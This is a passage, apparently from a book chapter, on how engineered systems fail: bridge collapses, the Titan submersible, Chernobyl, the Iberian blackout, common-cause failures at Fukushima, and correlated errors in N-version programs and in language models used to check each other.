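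Paul Sibly looked for a general pattern in such failures. According to American Scientist, his 1977 doctoral thesis was mainly about structures that failed because engineers extended existing designs or methods to new situations. The large metal bridges he studied collapsed at times when spans were getting longer or more slender, engineers were becoming more confident in their analysis, or safety factors were falling. Sibly and his adviser, A. C. Walker, also noticed that the collapses were about thirty years apart. Discover lists the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in 1970.

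The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. That is strikingly regular, but with only four gaps, one or two decisions about which collapses to count can create or remove the pattern. In 1850 the Angers suspension bridge in France collapsed under marching soldiers and killed 226 of them. Sibly may have had good reason to leave it out, since he was looking for designs that engineers had stretched too far, but including it would split the first gap into 3 years and 29.

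The engineer Henry Petroski used the pattern to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically in or around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*. The Millennium Bridge swayed that year, but it is a suspension bridge and did not collapse. After a steel truss bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, Petroski told Discover that 2007 might still be in the range. The forecast is hard to test if the date and the type of bridge can vary this much. Sibly's observation about longer spans and shrinking margins is more useful, and it does not depend on a thirty-year cycle.

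### The Titan submersible

The submersible Titan took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The cylinder wall was made of five glued layers, each about an inch thick. The hull had survived 13 dives to the wreck, at 3,840 metres, but on the last dive it failed at about 3,360 metres.

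The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) traces the first detectable damage to dive 80, on 15 July 2022. At the end of that dive, people on board and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. At about the same time, sensors on the hull recorded a burst of sound and a jump in strain (how much the material stretches or shortens under load).

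Investigators later plotted the strain against depth. Up to dive 80, the plot was a straight line. On the next three dives, some gauges showed a curve in roughly the first 500 metres, then the same straight line. The NTSB takes this as a sign that layers of Titan's hull had separated. At shallow depths the separated layers could respond differently to the water pressure, while further down they behaved much like an intact hull. The readings from the deepest part of the dive, where a failure would be most likely, therefore looked normal.

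OceanGate, which built and operated Titan, had the same data but plotted strain and depth against time, which made dives hard to compare. An NTSB engineer testified that readings from four of the eight gauges he described changed after the bang and stayed changed, according to Good Morning America's *NTSB engineer says Titan submersible's carbon-fiber hull showed 'anomalies'*. OceanGate's former engineering director described a minor "shift".

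Titan also had an acoustic alarm, which gave a yellow warning after 30 cracking sounds in a dive and a red one after 50. OceanGate had based these thresholds on an earlier hull and on scale models, all made by different methods. The count reset on each dive and excluded sounds at the surface. The alarm never went off in the dives after the bang.

OceanGate had never tested a hull of the final design to destruction, so it did not know what sounds would come before a failure or how strong the hull was. A calculation had put the cylinder's collapse depth at about 7,500 metres, but it assumed perfect geometry and fibre alignment. The deepest pressure test reached 4,200 metres, only 9 per cent deeper than the wreck.

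After looking at the data from dive 80, OceanGate's chief executive told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Titan then reached the wreck twice more. This showed that the hull was strong enough for those two dives, but not how much strength it had left or whether each dive weakened it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists the continued use of Titan without proper inspection among the main causes of the accident.

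The NTSB concludes that the hull suffered more damage after dive 82, from an unknown cause. OceanGate had left Titan outdoors in freezing weather, where any water inside the hull could have frozen and expanded, and later towed it about 2,900 nautical miles across open sea. The final failure was probably local buckling, in which part of the wall suddenly bends out of shape under compression.

Separated layers make buckling more likely because a wall's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness. Investigators found separations in the wreckage between the first and second layers and between the third and fourth. If both had run through the whole cylinder before the implosion, the five-inch wall would have acted like separate walls of 1, 2 and 2 inches. Their combined resistance is 1³ + 2³ + 2³ = 17, compared with 5³ = 125 for the intact wall, a loss of 86 per cent. Investigators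 could not tell how far the second separation had spread by then, so the real loss may have been much smaller.

Canadian investigators put more weight on gradual wear. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* describes tests on offcuts from the cylinder. Around the circumference, the material had a safety factor of 1.11, below the required 1.25. The board estimated that 24 earlier dives and pressure tests would have used up less than 0.00001 per cent of the hull's fatigue life if the cylinder was flawless, but more than 82 per cent if it was as weak as the weakest sample. A cylinder as strong as the strongest sample should have survived the last dive, but all three would have come through the same 24 dives and tests before it.

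### Early-warning signs

Some systems give measurable signs that they are approaching a threshold. With 150 walkers on the Millennium Bridge, a small sway takes 16 times as long to die away as on the empty bridge. A simple equation describes this kind of slowing. Let x be a small departure from a system's normal state and r the rate at which the system recovers:

dx/dt = −rx + random disturbances

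After a single push, x shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt), so the typical recovery time is 1/r. If random disturbances of constant strength s continue, x fluctuates with a variance of s²/(2r). As r falls towards zero, recovery slows and the fluctuations grow. Successive measurements also become more alike, because the correlation between two readings taken a time T apart is e^(−rT), which approaches 1.

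Experiments have shown this effect in living systems. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012), Veraart and colleagues exposed a population of cyanobacteria to increasingly stressful light and disturbed it by diluting it. The population recovered more slowly as it approached collapse.

False alarms are common partly because fluctuations can grow for reasons other than a loss of damping. If the random steps of the crowd are the main disturbance on the bridge, and the crowd grows from 40 to 80, the variance of the disturbance doubles. The fall in net damping from 75 to 50 multiplies the variance of the sway by another 1.5. The variance of the sway therefore triples, but it would have doubled even if damping had stayed the same. Pushing the bridge and timing its recovery would separate the two effects.

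Studies of past collapses can also make the warning signs look more reliable than they are. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that changed state by chance, without approaching a threshold. When they looked only at the runs in which a change had happened, the usual warning signs gave false positives more often.

Even a fairly good warning sign gives mostly false alarms if few systems are close to a threshold. Suppose that 2 systems in 100 are close to one, and that the sign appears in 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. On average it will appear in 1.6 systems that are close and 9.8 that are not, so about six alarms in seven are false.

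A system can also cross a threshold too quickly for the warning signs to show. In the example above, a sway takes 160 seconds to halve when there are 150 walkers. If one more walker joins every 7 seconds, the crowd reaches the threshold of 160 walkers in 70 seconds, before anyone could properly measure the slower recovery.

In other cases, a large random disturbance pushes a system into a new state while its recovery rate is still normal. Ditlevsen and Johnsen, in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010), found no early-warning signs of an approaching threshold in an ice-core record of abrupt climate changes during the last ice age. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the changes, which would make them very hard to predict.

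Titan's strain readings gave no gradual warning before dive 80 either. They followed a straight line until the bang, then changed all at once. The change appeared 11 months before the implosion, so it was still useful evidence, but finding it required comparing each dive with the previous one at the same depth.

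## Feedback and cascading failure

Once enough people were walking on the Millennium Bridge, the movement of the deck made them push harder on it, which moved it further. This is positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. AI systems that speed up AI research would create another such loop. Failures can also spread from part to part in a cascade, with each failure making others more likely. In both cases, the outcome depends on a multiplier, the size of each step relative to the one before. When the multiplier is close to 1, a tiny change in it can determine whether a disturbance dies away or grows. Nuclear physicists knew this and measured the multiplier in small experiments before they built the first reactor.

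### Chicago Pile-1

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by impurities, so k can be below 1. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes how physicists began measuring k in stacks of uranium and graphite in July 1941, without knowing whether it could exceed 1.

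If k is below 1 and a steady source supplies neutrons, the neutron level in the pile settles at 1/(1 − k) times the level from the source alone, which is 10 times when k is 0.9 and 100 times when k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the level keeps rising.

Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. On 2 December 1942, Fermi ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the reading would not level off. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book that uses reactors as an analogy for AI, the reading then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings increased it about 16,000-fold.

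Delayed neutrons made the growth slow enough to control. Most neutrons appear the moment an atom splits, but about 0.65 per cent come from the fragments, seconds or even a minute later. Fermi had raised k to 1.0006. The immediate (prompt) neutrons alone gave a multiplier of only 1.0006 × 0.9935 = 0.994, so the chain reaction could grow only once the delayed ones arrived.

Suppose that a generation of prompt neutrons takes a thousandth of a second, which is typical of a graphite pile. If all the neutrons had been prompt, the output would have grown 16,000-fold in about 16 seconds. Above a k of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the growth becomes almost that abrupt even for small further increases:

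| k | What the neutron level does |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Settles at 10 times the source level |
| 0.99 | Settles at 100 times the source level |
| 1.0006 | Doubles every two minutes |
| 1.01 | Doubles every fifth of a second |

The margin between Fermi's experiment and a runaway reaction was therefore about 0.6 per cent of k. Linear extrapolation from smaller piles would not have revealed this margin. Fermi knew about it from the physics of delayed neutrons and kept k well below the runaway point.

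The size of the increase is less certain than the prediction. The American Physical Society says the pile started at 3:25 pm and ran for 28 minutes, so it shut down at 3:53. But according to the Department of Energy's history, the accepted starting time is now 3:36. If the shutdown time is right, the pile ran for only 17 minutes, and at the same growth rate its output increased about 360-fold.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* also acknowledges that Fermi could have been wrong. An unknown effect that raised k as the output grew might have pushed the pile out of control before anyone could react. As an example of such a surprise, the paper cites Castle Bravo and gives the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick reject. The general point doesn't depend on that example, because k does change with output in reactors that produce useful power.

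### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water boils as it flows through a graphite core. The graphite slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms, while the water absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it replaces, so k rises as the water boils. An increase in power therefore produces more steam, which raises the power further. Engineers measure this effect with the void coefficient, the change in reactivity (roughly, in k) for a given change in the share of steam.

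The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) explains that the reactor's void coefficient varied with the age of the fuel and the position of the control rods. The design documents described it as negative. Calculations after the accident showed that it was negative with fresh fuel but positive once the reactor had settled into regular refuelling. In that state, losing all the water would have added four to five times the delayed-neutron fraction to the reactivity. In a reactor running steadily, a gain equal to that fraction is enough for prompt neutrons to sustain the reaction alone. If reactivity rose in proportion to the water lost, the reactor would have reached that point once steam replaced only another 20 to 25 per cent of the coolant volume.

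In normal operation other effects outweighed the steam, and a quick rise in power reduced the reactivity. Everyday experience therefore gave operators no sign of the danger. The accident happened during a test of whether a turbine, still spinning after its steam supply had stopped, could power the cooling pumps for a short time. The main steps were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to reduce power |
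| 14:00 | The grid controller in Kiev asks for a delay, and the reactor stays at half power |
| 23:10 | The reduction resumes |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power falls to 30 MW during a change of control system |
| 01:03 | Power steadies at 200 MW, and a seventh pump starts |
| 01:07 | An eighth pump starts |
| 01:23:04 | The turbine test begins, and four pumps start to slow down |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
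| 01:23:43 | Alarms report a rapid rise in power |
| 01:23:49 | A signal indicates a ruptured fuel channel |

The test plan called for 700 MW. The operators could not get back to that level because xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. To keep the reactor running at all, they pulled out most of the control rods. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and a calculation after the accident put the figure at 8. (OECD NEA's *Chernobyl* gives a minimum of 30, which INSAG-7 says came in only after the accident.)

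Pulling out the control rods made the void coefficient so positive that a rise in power increased the reactivity. It also left the rods too high to slow the reaction quickly. The extra pumps sent more water through the core than usual, and at such low power the water entered close to its boiling point. A small drop in flow or rise in power could then produce steam from near the bottom of the core upwards.

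The shutdown system made this worse. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, with 1.25 metres of water under the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reactivity in the lower core rose before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds for a core 7 metres high. At that average speed, the rods had moved about 1.2 metres, roughly the length of the water column, when the power alarms sounded.

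Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. INSAG-7 attributes it at least partly to the slowing pumps, which let more steam form, and considers the rods probably decisive. An article in NEI Magazine disputes the role of the pumps, arguing that the flow fell by only 10 per cent in 36 seconds, that the automatic regulator compensated, and that power did not rise before someone pressed the shutdown button. If that is right, the attempt to shut down the reactor set off the accident. INSAG thinks the answer matters little, because the rod defect could have caused the accident even if it did not.

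In 1986, Soviet experts described the Chernobyl accident as an improbable coincidence of rule violations. Some of these turned out not to be violations. For example, no rule prohibited running the reactor below 700 MW. The coincidence was also less improbable than it looked, because several of the dangerous conditions resulted from low power. Low power let xenon build up, which led the operators to withdraw control rods, and withdrawing the rods strengthened the feedback and disabled the shutdown system.

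Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had already discovered the rod defect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but never made them. Apparently, many people believed that the conditions in which the defect mattered would never occur.

### The branching model

Failures can multiply in the same way as neutrons in a chain reaction. When one line in a power grid fails, its current moves to other lines, which may then fail too. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) describes the simplest branching process model, in which each failure independently causes a random number of further failures, those cause more, and the cascade ends when a generation has no failures.

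Let r be the average number of failures that each failure causes. A single initial failure then leads on average to r failures in the next generation, r² in the one after, and so on. If r is below 1,

expected total = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

| r | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 41% |
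| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The last column assumes a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many other parts could fail but each is unlikely to.

Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the expected total from 10 to 20. Extrapolating in a straight line from the slope at 0.90 would give only 15. The change is hard to detect from small incidents, because the share of incidents that stop at the first failure drops only from 41 to 39 per cent. An engineer would need records of more than 2,000 incidents to measure that share to within two percentage points. The formula is also very sensitive to errors in r. If r is estimated at 0.90 but could be between 0.85 and 0.95, the expected total could be between about 7 and 20.

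When r reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a finite answer. But a real grid has a limited number of parts, so the cascade must eventually stop. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) notes that when r is above 1, cascades in the model either die out early or spread through much of the network.

Qi and colleagues point out that the model represents none of the physics of a blackout. It leaves out which lines are next to each other, how operators respond and how close each part is to its limit. It also keeps r constant, but r varies in records from a real grid.

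In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) studied 10,942 automatic line outages over 14 years at a North American utility. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into the same cascade, which gave 6,687 cascades, and 84 per cent of these stopped after the first generation of outages. Each outage led to 0.28 more on average, with 0.13 in cascades unrelated to weather and 0.55 in those related to it. Some of that difference probably doesn't come from outages spreading, because the method uses only timing to link them. If a storm breaks two lines half an hour apart, the second outage is counted as a consequence of the first.

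Dobson (2018) used the same records in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* and found that the longer a cascade had lasted, the more likely it was to continue. The fitted curve implies that about 17 per cent of cascades get past the first generation, 38 per cent of those get past the second, and 52 per cent of those get past the third.

If r stayed at 0.28, a single outage would lead on average to 0.28⁹ outages in the tenth generation, so the chance of a cascade getting that far would be at most about 1 in 95,000. On Dobson's curve, the chance is about 1 in 200, nearly 500 times higher, and about 1 in 27 during storms. An average over all cascades mostly reflects the short ones, so it is a poor guide to how a grid behaves after it has already lost several lines.

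### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of Europe's grid operators on its investigation, describes this as the first European blackout in which excessive voltage drove the cascade.

Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it without doing useful work. A local surplus raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it. Long transmission lines produce a surplus when they carry little current.

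In the half hour before the collapse, power flows across the grid swung back and forth twice. Operators cut exports to France and reconnected lines inside Spain, which stopped the swings but raised the voltage. Voltage had also dipped during the swings, so they had switched off some of the large coils (shunt reactors) that absorb reactive power. By 12:32, only about 58 per cent of the coils' capacity was in use, and switching on the rest took time because someone had to do it manually. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

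| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe | – |
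| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects | – |

In the Iberian blackout, the lost plants had been supplying power and also holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the initial 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars and the Badajoz plants about 200. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose protective relays then disconnected them as well. With less power flowing, the lines also absorbed less reactive power.

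In megawatts, the Badajoz loss was about twice the Granada loss, and the next group of losses was 1.3 times the Badajoz loss, so r in the branching model was above 1. The value of r also depended on how close the voltage was to the relays' limits, and every disconnection brought the voltage closer to them.

Albustami and Taha tested this mechanism on standard computer models of other grids. In three of them, the worst cascades disconnected 11, 4 and 17 plants. When the plants instead adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, the numbers fell to 2, 0 and 1. Nobody has yet compared the method with field measurements, but the simulations support the panel's view that the fixed power factor was a serious weakness.

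Grid operators had checked the system that morning, and the trade publication Digital Substation reports that every coordination calculation found the grid "N-1 secure", meaning that it could lose any single component and stay within its limits. But a standard N-1 check calculates the flows and voltages on the transmission network after it has settled, so it does not test whether losing one plant will trip a relay inside another a few seconds later. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the transmission-side voltage was 417.9 kV, below even the usual European limit of 420 kV. But the relays often measured voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it could be too high even when the transmission voltage was within its limit.

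The voltage limits left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some relays were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Thousands of rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also disconnected as the voltage rose.

The high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation on the official scale for grid incidents. According to a chapter reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, and a violation requires more than 30 seconds. A 30-second threshold suits slow problems that an operator can correct, but this grid collapsed in less than 30 seconds.

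The emergency defences were also designed for a different kind of accident. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance. These systems worked as designed on 28 April. But cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines and disconnects equipment that absorbs reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage. Like the control rods at Chernobyl, this response could worsen a danger it wasn't designed for.

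The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some people instead blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have lost synchronization with the rest of Europe even with significantly more inertia.

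Parts of the sequence remain uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no recordings of the fault, and that imprecise clocks made it hard to order events. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the disconnections in the 928 MW group. The evidence for the overvoltage cascade is therefore stronger for the Granada transformer and the overall pattern than for every plant in the chain.

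Albustami and Taha conclude that the mechanism of the accident was visible beforehand, although nobody could have predicted its exact path. UKERC adds that Spain's grid operator had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties together make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, in which failures spread by unplanned routes, as in his example of the chemical plant. The other is tight coupling, which means that events follow each other quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for health-care readers, describes a major accident in such settings as almost inevitable. By "normal", Perrow meant that these accidents are an inherent part of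 such systems, even if they are rare.

Both accidents fit this description. The voltage linked plants hundreds of kilometres apart, and the third group of disconnections ended only 21 seconds after the loss of the Granada transformer. At Chernobyl, the signal of a ruptured channel came nine seconds after the shutdown command.

Perrow also thought that organisations running such systems need both central control and local judgement, but cannot have both. Tight coupling leaves no time for debate, so staff must follow central orders and obey procedures strictly. But the systems are also complex, and no procedure covers every interaction, so the people on the spot must use their own judgement.

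Researchers who study high-reliability organisations dispute this. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had operated for long periods with very few serious accidents. They found that a carrier's crew follows the chain of command in routine work, but when a problem arises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about it. Such organisations also train constantly, keep backups and treat small errors as warnings. The researchers concluded that good organisation can make hazardous work reliable.

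A good safety record is weaker evidence against Perrow if the system was not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. Perrow himself used air traffic control as an example of a system that better organisation and technology had made less complex and less tightly coupled. The two sides therefore agree about some remedies and differ most over systems in which nobody can add much slack. *High reliability organizations* (2019) contrasts Perrow's doubts about nuclear plants with the views of the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who examines the same kinds of accident but is more confident that people can manage the risk.

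Perrow's theory is also hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record can rule out a future accident. The word "inevitable" adds to the difficulty. If a system has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent over 1,000 years and above 99.99 per cent over 10,000. This is true whether the system is simple or complex, so the prediction does not distinguish between the two.

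In a better test, researchers would rate systems for complexity and coupling before any accident, then compare accidents per year of operation among systems with similar hazards. The ratings would have to come first because almost any system looks more complex after an accident.

Chernobyl and the Iberian blackout only partly support the claim that such accidents are unavoidable. In both cases, people had identified an important weakness in advance and a remedy existed, but fixing one weakness might not have been enough. INSAG-7 says that a failed pump or a burst fuel channel could also have set off an almost identical accident in the same reactor, even with better control rods. After 1986, engineers sped up the shutdown system in the remaining RBMK reactors. They also added fixed absorbers and changed the fuel, which reduced the void coefficient and so weakened the feedback behind both the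 actual accident and the two hypothetical ones.

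## Independent failures and average conditions: two shortcuts in the arithmetic

Parts can fail together without a cascade if one outside event, such as a flood, disables them all, or if their designers made the same mistake. An analyst who treats such failures as independent multiplies their small probabilities, and can underestimate the chance of a joint failure by a factor of a hundred or more. Estimates of harm based on the average load can also be too low, because much of the harm may happen on the few worst days.

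### Two pumps and the beta factor

Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million demands.

To allow for shared causes, engineers can use the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. A handbook from the NRC splits each component's failure probability Q into an individual part and a shared part:

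Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Both pumps fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each happens to fail on its own:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the probability that both components fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about once in 10,000 demands. That is about 100 times the independent estimate, and the shared cause accounts for 99 per cent of the new total.

Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give measured values for US nuclear plants. Across all types of component, about 2 per cent of failures in a pair disabled both at once in 1997–2015, down from about 4 per cent in 1991–2005. When extreme conditions clogged the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, the share was 15 per cent. Applied to the two pumps, these shares give very different results:

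| Share of failures with a common cause | Both pumps fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 demands |
| 2% | Once in 48,000 |
| 4% | Once in 24,000 |
| 10% | Once in 9,900 |
| 15% | Once in 6,600 |

If failures were independent, a third pump would reduce the risk another thousandfold, to once in a billion. In the beta-factor model, it barely reduces the risk, because a shared cause always disables the whole group. Most US plants now use finer models, in which a shared cause can disable only some of the components. In Ma and Kvarfordt's data for groups of three, about 1.4 per cent of failures disabled exactly two components and 0.5 per cent disabled all three. With those figures, three pumps fail together about once in 210,000 demands, so the third pump reduces the risk by a factor of four to five.

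Analysts must also decide which components belong in the same group. The NRC's models usually group only similar parts within one system, because that is how the industry collects its data. Different types of diesel generator generally go in separate groups. The handbook warns that this can underestimate the risk, since the generators may still share a maintenance crew or an environment. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, despite their different power sources.

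### The flooding of Fukushima's backup power

When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, its emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, as designed, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). The tsunami began to arrive 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded generators, batteries, pumps and the panels that distribute electricity. Within five minutes, five of the six reactor units had lost alternating current, and three of those soon lost direct current too, including the power for their instruments.

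Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later concluded that the flood had disabled one of Unit 1's emergency power systems. The system lost voltage at about the time water reached the turbine building.

The earthquake that cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi also caused the tsunami that flooded its diesel generators and batteries, so the three power sources did not fail independently. When one event can disable every source, the reliability of each matters little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, and each of its two generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if a flood disables everything once in 1,000 years, the plant loses all power about that often. A third generator in the same basement would improve the first figure to once in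 10 million years but barely change the second.

Losing the instruments also hid further failures. When the power failed, fail-safe controls shut down Unit 1's isolation condenser, a cooling system, but the operators at first assumed it was still working.

Some equipment survived because the water did not reach it. An air-cooled generator at Unit 6 stood above the flood level and kept running, and by the next morning workers had connected it to Unit 5 as well. Unit 3's backup battery also escaped the flood and powered critical systems until it ran down. A generator from another manufacturer would have protected the plant against a shared design fault, but in a flooded basement it would have failed too.

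### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Keeping generators apart can protect them from a flood, but programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake. In N-version programming, several people each write their own version of a program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the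 results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, compared with an expected number below one under independence, and eight failed together on two cases.

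Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. That mistake made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. If their failures had been independent, the chance of even one overlap would have been less than 1 per cent.

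Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that it had tested casual classroom programming instead of proper N-version programming, that the program was too small to allow very different designs, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own study of six versions, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

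In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, so they thought it left less room for different designs than their own did.

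A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, then tested 20 versions of another program in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The group also rejected independence, which is strong evidence that the first result did not come from careless methods. The size of the effect differed, however. The failure rates below are the ones in Knight and Leveson's reply, and the last column is a rough calculation from the individual rates:

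| Experiment | One version | Majority of three | Majority of three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.000001 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Voting helped in both experiments. In the first, it made failures nearly 20 times rarer, but it would have made them about 650 times rarer if the failures had been independent. In the second, shared failures only about doubled the majority's failure rate. An engineer therefore cannot take a correction factor from one program and apply it to another. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

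Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability the most critical software needs. For critical aircraft systems, US regulators ask for no more than about one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

### One language model checking another

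Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with many versions of one program. Developers also use one model to judge the answers of another. Both methods work less well if different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

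Choosing models from different companies made little difference. In the first comparison, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time if they came from different companies and 62 per cent if they came from the same one. Accuracy mattered more, with the errors of more accurate models matching more often. A concurrent study by Goel and colleagues, using another measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

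Some of this agreement may have innocent explanations. People also find some wrong options more tempting than others, so 33 per cent is a low baseline. And if the answer key contains errors, two good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong, which would make accurate models in particular seem to share mistakes. But neither tempting options nor a faulty key easily explains why one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may differ.

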